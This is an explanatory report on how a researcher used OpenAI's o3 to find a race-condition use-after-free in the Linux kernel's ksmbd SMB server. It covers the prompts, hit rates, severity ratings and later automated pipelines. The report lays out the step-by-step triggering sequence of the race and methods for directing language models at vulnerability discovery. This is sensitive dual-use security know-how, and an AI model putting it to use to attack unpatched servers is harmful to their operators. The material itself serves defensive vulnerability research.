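# Sean Heelan's use of OpenAI o3 to find the Linux kernel vulnerability CVE-2025-37899

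## What are the two bugs, and how are they related?

Sean Heelan is a security researcher who has spent much of his career trying to automate the search for software flaws. He started a company in 2012 to build tools for semi-automated vulnerability discovery, began a doctorate at Oxford in 2016 on generating exploits automatically, and later co-founded Optimyze, which the software company Elastic bought in 2021. On 22 May 2025, Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The post drew attention partly because the method was simple. He sent code and instructions to o3 and read the answers, with no scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools, steps or checks). The bug also depends on how two simultaneous connections share data, and Heelan knew of no earlier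 public case of a language model finding such a bug.

### Background

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory and hardware for every other program, so a memory error in the kernel can crash the machine or, at worst, give an attacker control of it. SMB is a protocol for sharing files over a network, used for shared folders on Windows, and ksmbd is the Linux kernel's built-in SMB server. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD*, the server listens on network port 445 and passes each incoming command to a pool of worker threads, which are streams of instructions that can run at the same time. The server can therefore process several commands at once, even from the same client.

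Both bugs in Heelan's post are use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Kernel code requests memory, stores its address in a variable called a pointer, and frees the memory when it has finished. The kernel may then give the same memory to an unrelated task. If code then uses the old pointer, it will read or overwrite whatever is now stored there. This often causes a crash, but an attacker who can influence what fills the freed memory may be able to do much more.

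Each bug has a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog of security flaws. Heelan found by hand the first bug, CVE-2025-37778, and used it as a test case. This report calls it the Kerberos bug. The logoff bug, CVE-2025-37899, is the one o3 reported. It was a zero-day, meaning the maintainers did not know of it when o3 found it and so had no fix.

OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April 2025 as a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT and deprecated it for developers.

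### The Kerberos bug

Before a client can open files on an SMB server, it sends a "session setup" request to identify its user. The server records the login in a session, which holds a pointer to a user object, a block of memory with details such as the account's name. One way to log in is through Kerberos, in which a central server issues an encrypted ticket that confirms the user's identity.

The problem arises when a client authenticates again on a session that is already valid. The Kerberos code in ksmbd freed the existing user object before calling a second function to check the new credentials and attach a new user object. If the check failed, that function could return without attaching anything, which left the session pointing at freed memory. Heelan inferred that the programmers had assumed either that the second function would always supply a new object or that nothing would touch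 the old one after a failure. Both assumptions were wrong, and the function that had called the Kerberos code went on to use the freed object.

Heelan gave three reasons why this is not trivial to spot. Someone reading the code has to work out how a client gets a session into the valid state that triggers the free. They also have to see that some paths through the second function attach no new object, and work out how a request could take one of them. Finally, they have to realize that other parts of ksmbd can still reach the old object afterward.

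Heelan did not think it was a very hard bug either. He could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes, and following it takes little knowledge of the kernel or SMB beyond how ksmbd handles connections and session setup. The ksmbd functions between an arriving packet and the error total about 3,300 lines of code. As Heelan first described it, the bug does not depend on timing, because a single client can trigger it with a failed second login.

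### The logoff bug

o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs (independent queries with the same prompt and code) when Heelan supplied the code for session setup. He then supplied the code for all of the SMB commands together. Among the answers was a report about a different place where ksmbd freed the user object: the code that handles a request to log off.

The bug depends on session binding, the SMB feature that lets two network connections share one logged-in session. o3's report amounts to the following sequence:

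1. A client logs in on a first connection, then opens a second connection and binds it to the same session.
2. A request arrives on the second connection, for example to write to a file. Worker A starts on it and holds a pointer to the shared session.
3. Before worker A has finished, the client sends a logoff request on the first connection. Worker B starts on that.
4. Worker B waits for any other requests on the first connection to finish.
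5. Worker B frees the session's user object, then sets the session's pointer to null, a value that points to nothing.
6. Worker A, still busy with its own request, looks up the user object through the session, perhaps to check whether the user is a guest.

The wait in the fourth step would be a safeguard if the session had only one connection. But worker B waits only for requests on its own connection, and worker A is serving the other one. Worker B can therefore finish waiting and free the object before worker A has finished using it.

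A second safeguard also failed to protect the user object. In October 2024 Namjae Jeon, a ksmbd developer, had fixed an earlier race at logoff (a race is a bug whose effect depends on which of two threads acts first). His patch, *ksmbd: fix user-after-free from session log off*, gave the session a reference count, which tracks how many workers are using it, so that the kernel would not free a session still in use. The user object had no reference count, so worker A's reference to the session kept the session in memory but did not stop the kernel from freeing the user object that the session pointed to.

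The outcome of the last step depends on timing. If worker A finishes with the user object before worker B frees it, nothing goes wrong. If worker A follows the pointer after worker B frees the object but before worker B sets the pointer to null, worker A uses freed memory. According to o3's report, this could corrupt memory and let an attacker run code in the kernel. If worker A uses the pointer after it has been set to null, the likely result is a crash.

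In the message attached to his fix, Heelan describes the bug with a slightly different example. In it, the second connection is still binding to the session when the logoff arrives, and the session setup code uses the freed object. The flaw is the same in both examples, because any request that uses the user object after it has been freed can trigger the bug.

### The first Kerberos fix and its replacement

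Heelan wrote his fix for the Kerberos bug before o3 was available. *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate* (Heelan, 2025), dated 7 April, added one statement that set the session's pointer to null right after the memory was freed. If the login then failed, the session would hold a null pointer instead of the address of freed memory. The kernel's maintainers accepted the patch, and on 25 April Greg Kroah-Hartman added it to a stable branch, a version of the kernel that receives only fixes.

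o3's report on the logoff bug showed Heelan that his patch for the Kerberos bug was not enough. The logoff code already freed the user object and then set the pointer to null, as his patch did, but was still vulnerable. A worker serving another connection on the same session can use the pointer in the short interval between those two steps, and nothing in the Kerberos code prevented that. So the patch fixed the simple version of the Kerberos bug, in which one client's failed login leaves a stale pointer behind, but not a version that works much like the logoff bug.

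Heelan had already used session binding to reach an earlier vulnerability in ksmbd, but he did not think of it when he wrote the Kerberos patch. He did not name the earlier vulnerability, though a patch by Jeon, *ksmbd: fix session use-after-free in multichannel connection*, credits him with reporting a race of this sort. He then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some proposed the same inadequate fix as his, while others included the point he had missed, that session binding made setting the pointer to null insufficient. He concluded that he would "in theory" have done a better job of the repair with o3 than he did without it, but so many of its reports were wrong that he was not sure he would have read each one carefully enough to notice the point.

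The kernel's history supports his account of the two repairs. In the message for his second Kerberos patch, Heelan explained that another thread could use the user object after it was freed but before the pointer was set to null. The new patch removed the early free. When a client authenticates again, ksmbd now leaves the existing object in place and compares it with the user identified by the new login. It rejects the login if they differ, and the session keeps its original object if they match. In both cases, ksmbd discards only the object created for the new login, which no other thread has accessed.

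Heelan (2025), in *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff*, fixed the logoff code only by deleting the four lines that freed the user object and cleared the pointer. Logging off still marks the session as expired, but it no longer frees the user object while workers may need it.

Steve French, who maintains the kernel's SMB server code, committed the logoff fix on 25 April, nine days after o3's release. Three days later, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, merged it and the revised Kerberos fix into the main version in *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'* (2025). Both fixes were therefore public almost a month before Heelan's post.

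The flaw in the first Kerberos patch received its own CVE number. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37924* (2025), a copy of that entry, lists 6.14.6 as the first safe release in the 6.14 series, but the original patch came out in 6.14.4. Anyone who stopped updating at 6.14.4 therefore had an incomplete fix. Yongjian Sun, a Huawei engineer who adapted the second patch for an older kernel, wrote in *[PATCH OLK-5.10] ksmbd* that the first one "still has issues".

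### Severity and exposure

The title of Heelan's post calls the logoff bug "remote", meaning that an attacker can reach it over a network, but not every vulnerability database classifies it that way. Bugs are usually rated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker would reach the bug, how difficult the attack is and how much damage it could do. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists the company's own rating alongside those of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, and cve.org, the CVE program's site.

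| | Red Hat | NVD | cve.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Attack vector | Local | Local | Network |
| Difficulty of attack | High | Low | Low |
| Privileges needed | Low | Low | Low |
| Damage | Crash only | Crash, data theft, tampering | Crash, data theft, tampering |

The whole gap between 7.8 and 8.8 comes from the attack vector. "Local" would mean that the attacker already has some access to the machine, which doesn't fit the bug well. Heelan's description looks right on this point, because ksmbd exists to take commands from other computers, and every step of the sequence that o3 described begins with a request sent over a connection. The kernel project used the same reasoning in MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the official record of the Kerberos bug, where it chose "network" because ksmbd listens on port 445 and the faulty code runs on requests from remote clients.

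Red Hat has a better case for rating the attack as difficult, because the logoff bug needs two workers to collide within a short interval. Its view that a crash is the worst outcome is harder to judge. o3's report claimed a more serious outcome, but Heelan published no proof of concept (an input or program that triggers the bug, showing that it is real). The NVD entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025), labels his post "Exploit", although the post only explains the bug.

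The ratings also changed over time. OpenCVE (2025), a site that logs changes to vulnerability entries, shows 5.5 in May 2025, 4.7 in June and 7.8 in November. Someone who looked the bug up in the weeks after Heelan's post would have found a fairly mild score.

According to all three of its severity ratings, the logoff bug requires the attacker to have an ordinary account on the server. The kernel project rated the Kerberos bug 9.8 out of 10 on the assumption that the attacker needs no account, because some servers allow guest access. On those servers, a client can get a valid session without credentials and then fail a Kerberos login. On servers that don't allow guest access, the attacker would have to log in first.

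The two bugs affect only Linux machines that run ksmbd. To run it, an administrator needs a kernel that includes it, and has to load it if it comes as a separate module, set up a shared folder and start a companion program. The kernel documentation shows the option labeled "experimental" in the configuration menu. Many Linux file servers instead use Samba, an SMB server that runs outside the kernel. Red Hat explained in *CVE-2025-38191*, an advisory on another ksmbd bug, that its kernels neither enable nor provide ksmbd and that the company relies on Samba.

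The logoff bug affected ksmbd in kernels from version 5.15 onward, and the fix reached different release series at different times. Releases 6.12.28 and 6.14.6 contained it. Nazar Kalashnikov resubmitted Heelan's four-line deletion for the older 6.6 series only in November 2025, as *[PATCH 6.6] ksmbd*. Debian's *CVE-2025-37899* lists 6.1.159 as the first fixed kernel version for the "bookworm" release, although the 6.1 series had received the revised Kerberos fix 21 releases earlier, in 6.1.138.

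## How did Heelan run o3, and how often was it right?

When OpenAI released o3, Heelan was auditing ksmbd by hand, partly to take a break from building tools around language models. He used several bugs he had already found there as a quick benchmark for the new model, but his post covers only one of them, the Kerberos bug. Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform as the model in an automated bug-finding system. Such a system has to search code without being told where a bug is, so he looked for a rule that a program could use to choose the code, instead of picking out suspicious functions himself.

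### What Heelan sent to the model

Ideally, a tool would hand the model a whole codebase. Heelan considered this impractical in 2025, because a model accepts only so much text in one query and tends to perform worse as the input grows. He decided to take one SMB command at a time. Each command has a handler, the function in ksmbd that carries it out. The experiment went as follows:

1. He started with the handler for session setup, which leads to the Kerberos bug.
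2. He added the functions that the handler calls, the functions that those call, and so on to a call depth of three.
3. He added the code that reads data from the network, parses a request, selects a handler and closes the connection afterward. Without it, o3 would have had to guess how ksmbd sets up its data, and he expected more false positives.
4. He combined the code with written instructions and sent everything to o3 as one query, using a command-line tool called llm.
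5. He repeated the query 100 times and saved the answers.

The code was about 3,300 lines long, or 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). Because o3 had no tools, it could not run the code or look up other parts of the kernel.

Heelan put the main instructions in a system prompt (*system_prompt_uafs.prompt*), a text that sets a model's role and rules before the actual request. He told o3 to act as an expert on Linux kernel vulnerabilities and look for dangling pointers (pointers to freed memory) that lead to use-after-free bugs. Most of the prompt concerns false positives. Before reporting a bug, o3 had to write out the path from the code's entry point to the error, work out how an attacker could satisfy every condition on the way, and then check its reasoning for contradictions and assumptions. If an important function was missing, it had to ask for the definition.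 Heelan also told it that reporting nothing was better than reporting something false or hypothetical.

Heelan also gave o3 a short explanation of ksmbd and its threat model (what an attacker can control) in *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*. Attackers can connect over the network, but Heelan told o3 to trust the companion program outside the kernel that handles part of the login process. Some of this may have worked as a hint. Heelan mentioned that the companion program can return errors, and the Kerberos bug requires a failed login. He also mentioned that ksmbd can process requests concurrently, which the logoff bug depends on.

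Heelan did not know whether the system prompt helped because he had not run enough tests, and he compared writing it to "saying a prayer". In *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter described such prompts as "vibes-based incantations" and asked where the engineering came in. Another thought that giving a model relevant context has lasting value, while the effect of particular phrases will vary from one model to the next. That seems plausible, but Heelan's results can't confirm it because he published figures for only one system prompt.

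### Results for the Kerberos bug

Heelan also tried two earlier models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the Kerberos bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, compared with 8 of 100 for o3. The table gives all the counts Heelan published, including those from a second experiment in which he gave o3 much more code.

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the Kerberos bug | Runs that reported no bug | False positives |
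|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Session setup | 8 of 100 | 66 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Session setup | 3 of 100 | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Session setup | 0 of 100 | Not published | Not published |
| o3 | All command handlers | 1 of 100 | Not published | Not published |

The three counts in the first row add up to 102, although there were only 100 runs. Heelan does not explain this in his post. He may have counted runs in the first two cases and individual reports in the third, since one answer can contain more than one report.

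o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs, a hit rate of 8%. Its precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, was 8 out of 36, or about 22%. (The counts are slightly inconsistent. If 66 runs reported nothing, then 34 reported something, which would make precision 24%.) The hit rate determines how many queries someone has to pay for. Precision matters more to the person who reads the reports, because a run that reports no bug takes almost no time to check. That person would have read about three and a half false reports for each correct one.

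The system prompt included an assurance that its checks would keep o3 from ever reporting a false positive, but more than three-quarters of o3's reports were false. The prompt may still have reduced the number of false reports, and it may also have discouraged o3 from reporting the real bug in some of the 66 runs in which it reported no bug. Only a comparison with a different prompt could show either effect.

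Heelan described o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the counts are too small to establish that. The two models had 11 hits in 200 runs, 8 for o3 and 3 for Sonnet 3.7. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time, so this is weak evidence that o3 was better. The evidence that o3 was better than Claude Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger, because a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

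The comparison with Claude Sonnet 3.7 may also have been unfair. Heelan found o3's answers similar to a human bug report, though sometimes too brief, while Sonnet's read more like a work log. A commenter in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* suggested that Heelan had probably not given Sonnet a separate space to think, so it had to mix its reasoning with its report. o3 always reasons before it answers, but Sonnet 3.7 did so only if the user turned on its thinking mode. The command Heelan published doesn't turn it on, but it doesn't name a model either, so he may have left out some settings. A reader asked about the thinking mode under his post, and Heelan's reply did not address it.

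### The larger input and the logoff bug

Heelan then supplied all of the command handlers at once, because if o3 could still find bugs this way, a tool could simply send it entire files. The handlers are all in one file of about 9,000 lines, and with the connection code the input came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. Heelan again ran the query 100 times.

This time o3 found the Kerberos bug in only one run. Fisher's test gives stronger evidence of a difference here than it did in the comparison of the two models. If the larger input made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 3.5% of the time. So the extra code probably did make o3 less likely to find the bug, though the experiment doesn't show why. o3 may do worse on long inputs in general. It also had many more functions to consider, including at least one other with a real bug, so some runs may have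 reported on a different part of the code.

Heelan found the logoff bug in the outputs of the other runs, though he had not been looking for it. A program that checked each answer only for the Kerberos bug would have marked that report as a false positive, but Heelan knew ksmbd well enough to see that it was right. A commenter in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* said that Heelan's familiarity with the code put him in a good position to do the triage (deciding which reports are real), and that the larger gains would come from automating that work.

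Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at "~1:50 in this case" but didn't show how he got it. The figure doesn't fit the first experiment, where the ratio of correct to false reports was 1 to 3.5, so it presumably describes the second. If it means one real report for every 50 false ones, the share of reports that were correct fell from about 22% to about 2%. He may instead have been counting runs. If one run found the Kerberos bug and another found the logoff bug, 2 of the 100 runs would have been useful, or 1 in 50.

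He never said how many runs found the logoff bug. He wrote that he found "a report" of it, which suggests a single run but doesn't rule out others. Several accounts of the case nevertheless give a number:

- Some say that o3 found the zero-day in 8 of 100 runs. That is the result for the Kerberos bug in the first experiment, where the input did not include the logoff handler.
- Simon Willison (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, wrote that o3 found the new bug in 1 of 100 runs. Willison developed the llm tool that Heelan used, and his summary is otherwise accurate. In Heelan's post, however, the figure of 1 in 100 refers to the Kerberos bug in the second experiment.
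- A Telegram post that CIRCL recorded in June 2025 put the rate at about 1 in 50 runs, apparently by treating the signal-to-noise ratio as a hit rate.

The last two figures could turn out to be close to the truth, but Heelan's post does not support either of them.

### How many runs does it take?

A low hit rate matters less if the query is cheap to repeat. In a reply to a reader, Heelan compared this use of a language model to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. He argued that it would not matter if 99% of a model's answers were nonsense, as long as there was some way to filter them out.

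If each run has the same chance *p* of finding a bug, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the 8% rate from the first experiment, a single run will probably miss the bug, but 28 runs have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. They would also produce about eight false positives on average. At the 1% rate from the second experiment, reaching a 90% chance takes about 230 runs.

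The difference in input tokens is larger than the difference in runs, because each query in the second experiment was almost four times as long. The 28 short runs would use about 760,000 input tokens, and the 230 long ones about 23 million. This comparison overstates the advantage of the short input for someone auditing all of ksmbd, who would need a separate batch of queries for every command. The long input covers all the commands at once, which is how o3 came to find the logoff bug in Heelan's experiment.

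These estimates are rough because they depend on so few hits. With 8 hits in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5% to 15%, so reaching a 90% chance of finding the bug could take between about 14 and 65 runs. The estimate of 230 runs is much less certain because it comes from a single hit. The true rate in that case could be as high as 5%, which would require about 40 runs, or low enough to require thousands.

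Luck may also have helped Heelan find the logoff bug. If o3 had a 1% chance of finding it per run, the same experiment of 100 runs would miss it 37% of the time. So 100 runs that find nothing are not good evidence that the code is safe.

### Limits of the design

All of the hit rates come from one bug of middling difficulty that Heelan chose, and the models could have ranked differently on another bug. He did not test any code without use-after-free bugs, so the experiment does not show how often o3 would raise a false alarm on such code.

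Heelan also used what he knew about the Kerberos bug to set up the test. He gave o3 the handler that leads to it and said which type of bug to look for. A program could follow his rule for selecting code, but he set the call depth at three because that included everything needed to understand this bug. A real system would have to choose a depth without knowing the bug in advance. Too shallow a depth would leave out necessary code, and too deep a one would lengthen the input, which seems to lower the hit rate. So the 8% is the rate for a search that someone has already directed to the right code. noperator, a security blogger who later did similar work on the kernel, listed the choice of code and false positives among the problems that Heelan's post left open.

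This objection applies less to the logoff bug, because Heelan didn't know it existed and so could not have arranged the input around it. He still told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, though, and the one it found involves the same user object as the Kerberos bug.

Other researchers can repeat the first experiment only approximately. Heelan deleted the code file he had given o3 and had to regenerate it for publication. He believed the new file was effectively identical but did not rerun the experiment. Shenlong's *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*, an automated archive of exploit code, lists eight files in his public repository. They include the prompts, the session setup code and two sample answers about the Kerberos bug, one from o3 and one from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not the 12,000-line input from the second experiment. None of the files is a proof of concept, despite the "PoC" in the archive's title.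 Heelan's post also quotes o3's report on the logoff bug, so three answers from the 400 runs have been published.

So few answers are available that nobody else can check how Heelan sorted them. He did not describe his criteria for a correct report. He evidently didn't require a correct fix, since some of the reports he counted as finding the Kerberos bug proposed the same inadequate fix that he had. He also did not report crashing a server with the logoff bug. The evidence that the bug is real comes from his reading of the code and from the kernel maintainers, who accepted his fix.

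Heelan intended to fill some of these gaps. He promised a post on how o3 performed across all the bugs he had found in ksmbd, and said he would report back once he had tested whether the system prompt helped. He also said he would include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models in new experiments. None of these results had appeared on his blog by August 2026. His only post between the o3 post and that date, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, from January 2026, describes experiments with newer models on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. That time he published the raw data and the code needed to repeat the work.

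## What did the case show about what language models can do?

### What Heelan claimed

Heelan concluded that with o3, language models had made "a leap forward in their ability to reason about code", and that people who look for vulnerabilities should start paying close attention. He thought o3 could already make experts much more efficient, though he didn't expect it to replace them. His rough guide was that o3 has a reasonable chance of solving a problem, or helping someone solve it, if the problem fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

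Heelan's evidence supports some of these claims better than others. His claim of a "leap" rests more on o3 finding the logoff bug than on the benchmark, where the gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could easily have been chance. The 10,000-line limit is a judgment, because he tested inputs of about 3,300 and 12,000 lines but nothing in between. o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs on the shorter input and 1 of 100 on the longer one. He did not measure how much time o3 saved him. His best evidence that it helps experts is that its reports showed him a flaw in his own patch.

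Heelan also claimed, more modestly, that o3 was correct often enough to be worth an expert's time, which fits the results well. Models since GPT-4 had shown hints of promise in vulnerability research, he wrote, but had disappointed on real problems. For someone who already knew ksmbd, finding one new kernel vulnerability justified reading the output of 100 runs.

### Was it a first?

Heelan wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding "a vulnerability of that nature", meaning one that depends on how simultaneous connections share an object. It was not the first zero-day found by AI, and Heelan did not claim it was.

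Google had already announced in November 2024 that Big Sleep, an AI agent, had found an exploitable memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). An agent is a language model that can use tools and act on the results over many steps. The bug was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory before the start of the block it should be using. Google told SQLite's developers in early October, and they fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

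Google's claim to be first was also narrow. It believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. According to ITPro, Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other types of vulnerabilities.

Heelan's claim is compatible with Google's, because the SQLite bug is a mistake about the bounds of a block of memory, not about timing between threads. Big Sleep also grew out of a Google project called Naptime. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) explains that Naptime gave a model debugging tools, an environment to experiment in and a separate system to verify its findings. o3 had only the text of the code, so Heelan's result was new both in the kind of bug and in how little the model needed to find it.

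Happe took the case as a sign that language models can find zero-days but are not reliable. He mistakenly used the hit rate for the Kerberos bug, but his conclusion would hold at any plausible rate for the logoff bug.

### How much of the work did Heelan do?

Heelan chose the code, told o3 which type of bug to look for, described what an attacker could do, and recognized the correct report. A skeptic could argue that this was most of the work. A commenter on his post, signing as Ryan, suggested that Heelan had technically discovered the logoff bug himself while reviewing o3's false positives.

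o3 deserves credit for explaining the bug. Its report named the object, the two connections and the missing wait, so Heelan had to check an explanation rather than construct one. But the choice of code probably mattered a great deal. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, tested newer models on a remotely exploitable bug in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, another operating system. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 identified the faulty function in only 2 of 8 tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 8, but only after first naming something else. Given just the relevant function, both models and Google's Gemini found the bug and explained it correctly. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it sells tools that select code for analysis, but Heelan's own hits also fell from 8 to 1 when he gave o3 more code.

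But software can take over much of what Heelan did. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence on language models in vulnerability research and rates systems by how much work they leave to a human and by the share of their results that are correct. It found that by August 2025, three months after Heelan's post, an agent could find and confirm vulnerabilities in a given target with no human help and with expert precision. The agent examined Android apps, and 97% of the zero-days it reported were real.

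Lbath and colleagues do not credit a system with any level of autonomy on their scale if most of its results are wrong, and more than three-quarters of o3's reports in the first experiment were wrong. In the same month as Heelan's post, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent that audits whole code repositories. o3's precision was therefore poor even for its time, but it stood out for finding a bug this difficult with no supporting software.

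### Slice

In the most direct follow-up to Heelan's experiment, Caleb Gross, who blogs as noperator, tried to automate the choice of code. He wanted to find the Kerberos bug consistently, without knowing the codebase or having to compile it. He kept some of Heelan's constraints, looking only for use-after-free bugs, following function calls to a depth of three and giving the models no tools. His write-up, *slice*, describes a program that narrows down the candidates in four stages.

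| Stage | Question | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL query | Does any code appear to use an object that other code frees? | 1,722 |
| Call-depth limit | Does a chain of at most three calls connect the two places? | 217 |
| GPT-5 mini | Can the program get from the free to the use, and is it the same object? | About 9 |
| GPT-5 | Under what conditions could this happen, and could an attacker exploit it? | Usually 1 |

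CodeQL is a GitHub tool for searching code by its structure. Its standard queries for use-after-free bugs found nothing in ksmbd, and Gross thought this was because they were designed to avoid false alarms. He therefore wrote a much more permissive query and relied on the language models to filter the results.

GPT-5 reported the Kerberos bug in all 10 of Gross's runs, which cost an average of $3.35 each. In one run it also reported a second possible bug, which he had not yet checked, in code for a different type of network connection. The first full run took about seven minutes.

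This is far better than o3's 8 in 100, and the way Slice divides up the code may explain part of the gain. GPT-5 mini read about 395,000 tokens per run, almost twice the size of the whole ksmbd directory, so the filtering did not reduce the total reading. It did split the reading into 217 separate questions of about 1,800 tokens each, while Heelan had asked o3 a single open question about 27,000 tokens of code. But Gross also used newer models and did not run GPT-5 on Heelan's original prompt, so his results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the filtering.

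The perfect score also needs caution, because ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%. More importantly, Gross knew which bug he was looking for. He checked that his query's output included the Kerberos bug before he continued, and he took the call depth from Heelan, who had chosen it to fit this bug. Gross also altered the code so that CodeQL would read sections it would otherwise have skipped as optional. The 10 out of 10 therefore measures how often the pipeline finds a known bug again. It does show that a cheap pipeline can pick that bug out of 1,722 candidates with almost no false reports. This matters because triage was the weakest part of Heelan's experiment.

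None of Slice's ten runs reported the logoff bug, although it was still in the code. Gross analyzed version 6.15-rc3, a test release of the kernel that came out before Torvalds merged the logoff fix.

The call-depth limit explains why. In the Kerberos bug, the function that uses the freed object also called the function that freed it, so a chain of calls connects them. In the logoff bug, one worker frees the object in the logoff handler while another uses it in, for example, the write handler. Neither handler calls the other, so no call depth would connect them. GPT-5 mini would probably have rejected the pair anyway, because it had to judge whether the program could proceed from the free to the use, which is impossible within a single thread. The limit removed most of the noise, but it also excluded bugs that span threads, the class that had made Heelan's result interesting. His broad, noisy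 query had no such limit.

### How similar are the two bugs?

Ryan was not surprised that o3 found the logoff bug, because it is closely related to the Kerberos bug. In both bugs, ksmbd frees the user object while something else can still access it. A search for places where ksmbd frees memory would also eventually lead to the logoff handler.

However, Heelan had not described the Kerberos bug to o3, so o3 was not working from an example. The resemblance also did not help Heelan, who had patched the Kerberos bug without noticing the logoff bug.

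The resemblance is also only partial, as Slice's results suggest. The tool found one bug every time and missed the other every time. A general rule about freed memory would not have been enough to find the logoff bug either. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts security rules from old patches and gives them to a language model. One of its examples of a broken rule is code that uses freed memory without having set the pointer to null. The logoff code did set its pointer to null, so a model that applied only this rule would have had a reason to consider the code safe.

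Finding variants of known bugs is useful. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* notes that Google built Big Sleep partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, and fuzzing was not catching them. Zhu and colleagues cite a Google count for 2022 in which at least half of 18 zero-days were variants of patched bugs. Even a direct search can miss such variants. Big Sleep found a bug in one compiler in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but a bug with the same cause in a second compiler went unnoticed until *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reported it.

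The case is limited evidence that language models can do original work, because o3 found a new instance of a well-known type of bug in a place where someone had reason to look.

### Does it matter whether o3 understands code?

Ryan objected mainly to Heelan's wording, because Heelan had written that o3 was able to "comprehend" the problem. Ryan answered that language models do not understand or reason about anything, because they only predict which characters come next. He thought it was reckless for people in security to believe otherwise, since they might then rely on models to analyze how code behaves.

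Heelan replied that he had given almost no thought to what reasoning is and cared only whether he could build useful things with the tool. He wrote that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. He found it a hindrance to think of models as reasoning, and preferred to treat each run as a sample from a distribution of possible answers, as in fuzzing. Ryan accepted this but still worried that the industry would hand too much analysis to models.

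Part of their disagreement can be tested. A vulnerable function and its patched version usually look almost identical, so a model that goes by appearance will struggle to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the leading models at the time told the two apart in less than 12% of cases. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested a small model that scores code without writing out any reasoning. It scored a vulnerable function higher than an unrelated harmless one about 73% of the time. When the comparison was with the function's own patched version, that fell to 56%, where guessing would achieve 50%.

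Heelan did not run this test on o3, although he could have sent it the same prompt with the repaired code. His results are mixed. Some of o3's reports proposed the same inadequate fix as Heelan's, a standard remedy that a model could repeat without analyzing the code. Others explained why that fix would fail, which requires following what two connections do to the same object. o3 probably did not recall either bug from its training data, because the logoff bug was unknown and Heelan wrote his first Kerberos patch only nine days before OpenAI released o3.

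Heelan's comparison with fuzzing has a weakness, because a crash caused by a fuzzer is itself evidence of a bug, while a report from o3 is only an argument that someone has to check. In his experiment, Heelan checked the reports himself by reading them.

### Checking reports by running the code

Since then, many researchers have made the check automatic. An agent runs the software and tries to trigger the suspected bug. The model can still be wrong about where a bug is, so its report counts only if the attempt causes an error that a separate program can detect. For memory bugs, that program is often a sanitizer, which adds checks to the code that report an error as soon as the code accesses freed memory or memory outside its allocated block. The kernel's version is the Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN).

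nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, from April 2026, contrasts the two methods. In 2025, people typically asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, which is essentially what Heelan did. It sometimes worked very well but mostly produced reports that nobody could reproduce. In the newer method, one agent goes through the code file by file and collects hundreds of possible bugs. A second agent works out how to reach each location in the running program, and a third tries to trigger the bug. Candidates that fail along the way never reach a maintainer.

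*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The agents could browse the code, start and control virtual machines, and use a debugger. They reproduced more than half of the bugs, including some that became public after the models' training data ended. Since the bugs were already known, the result measures how well agents can confirm a bug and is only weak evidence of how well they can find one.

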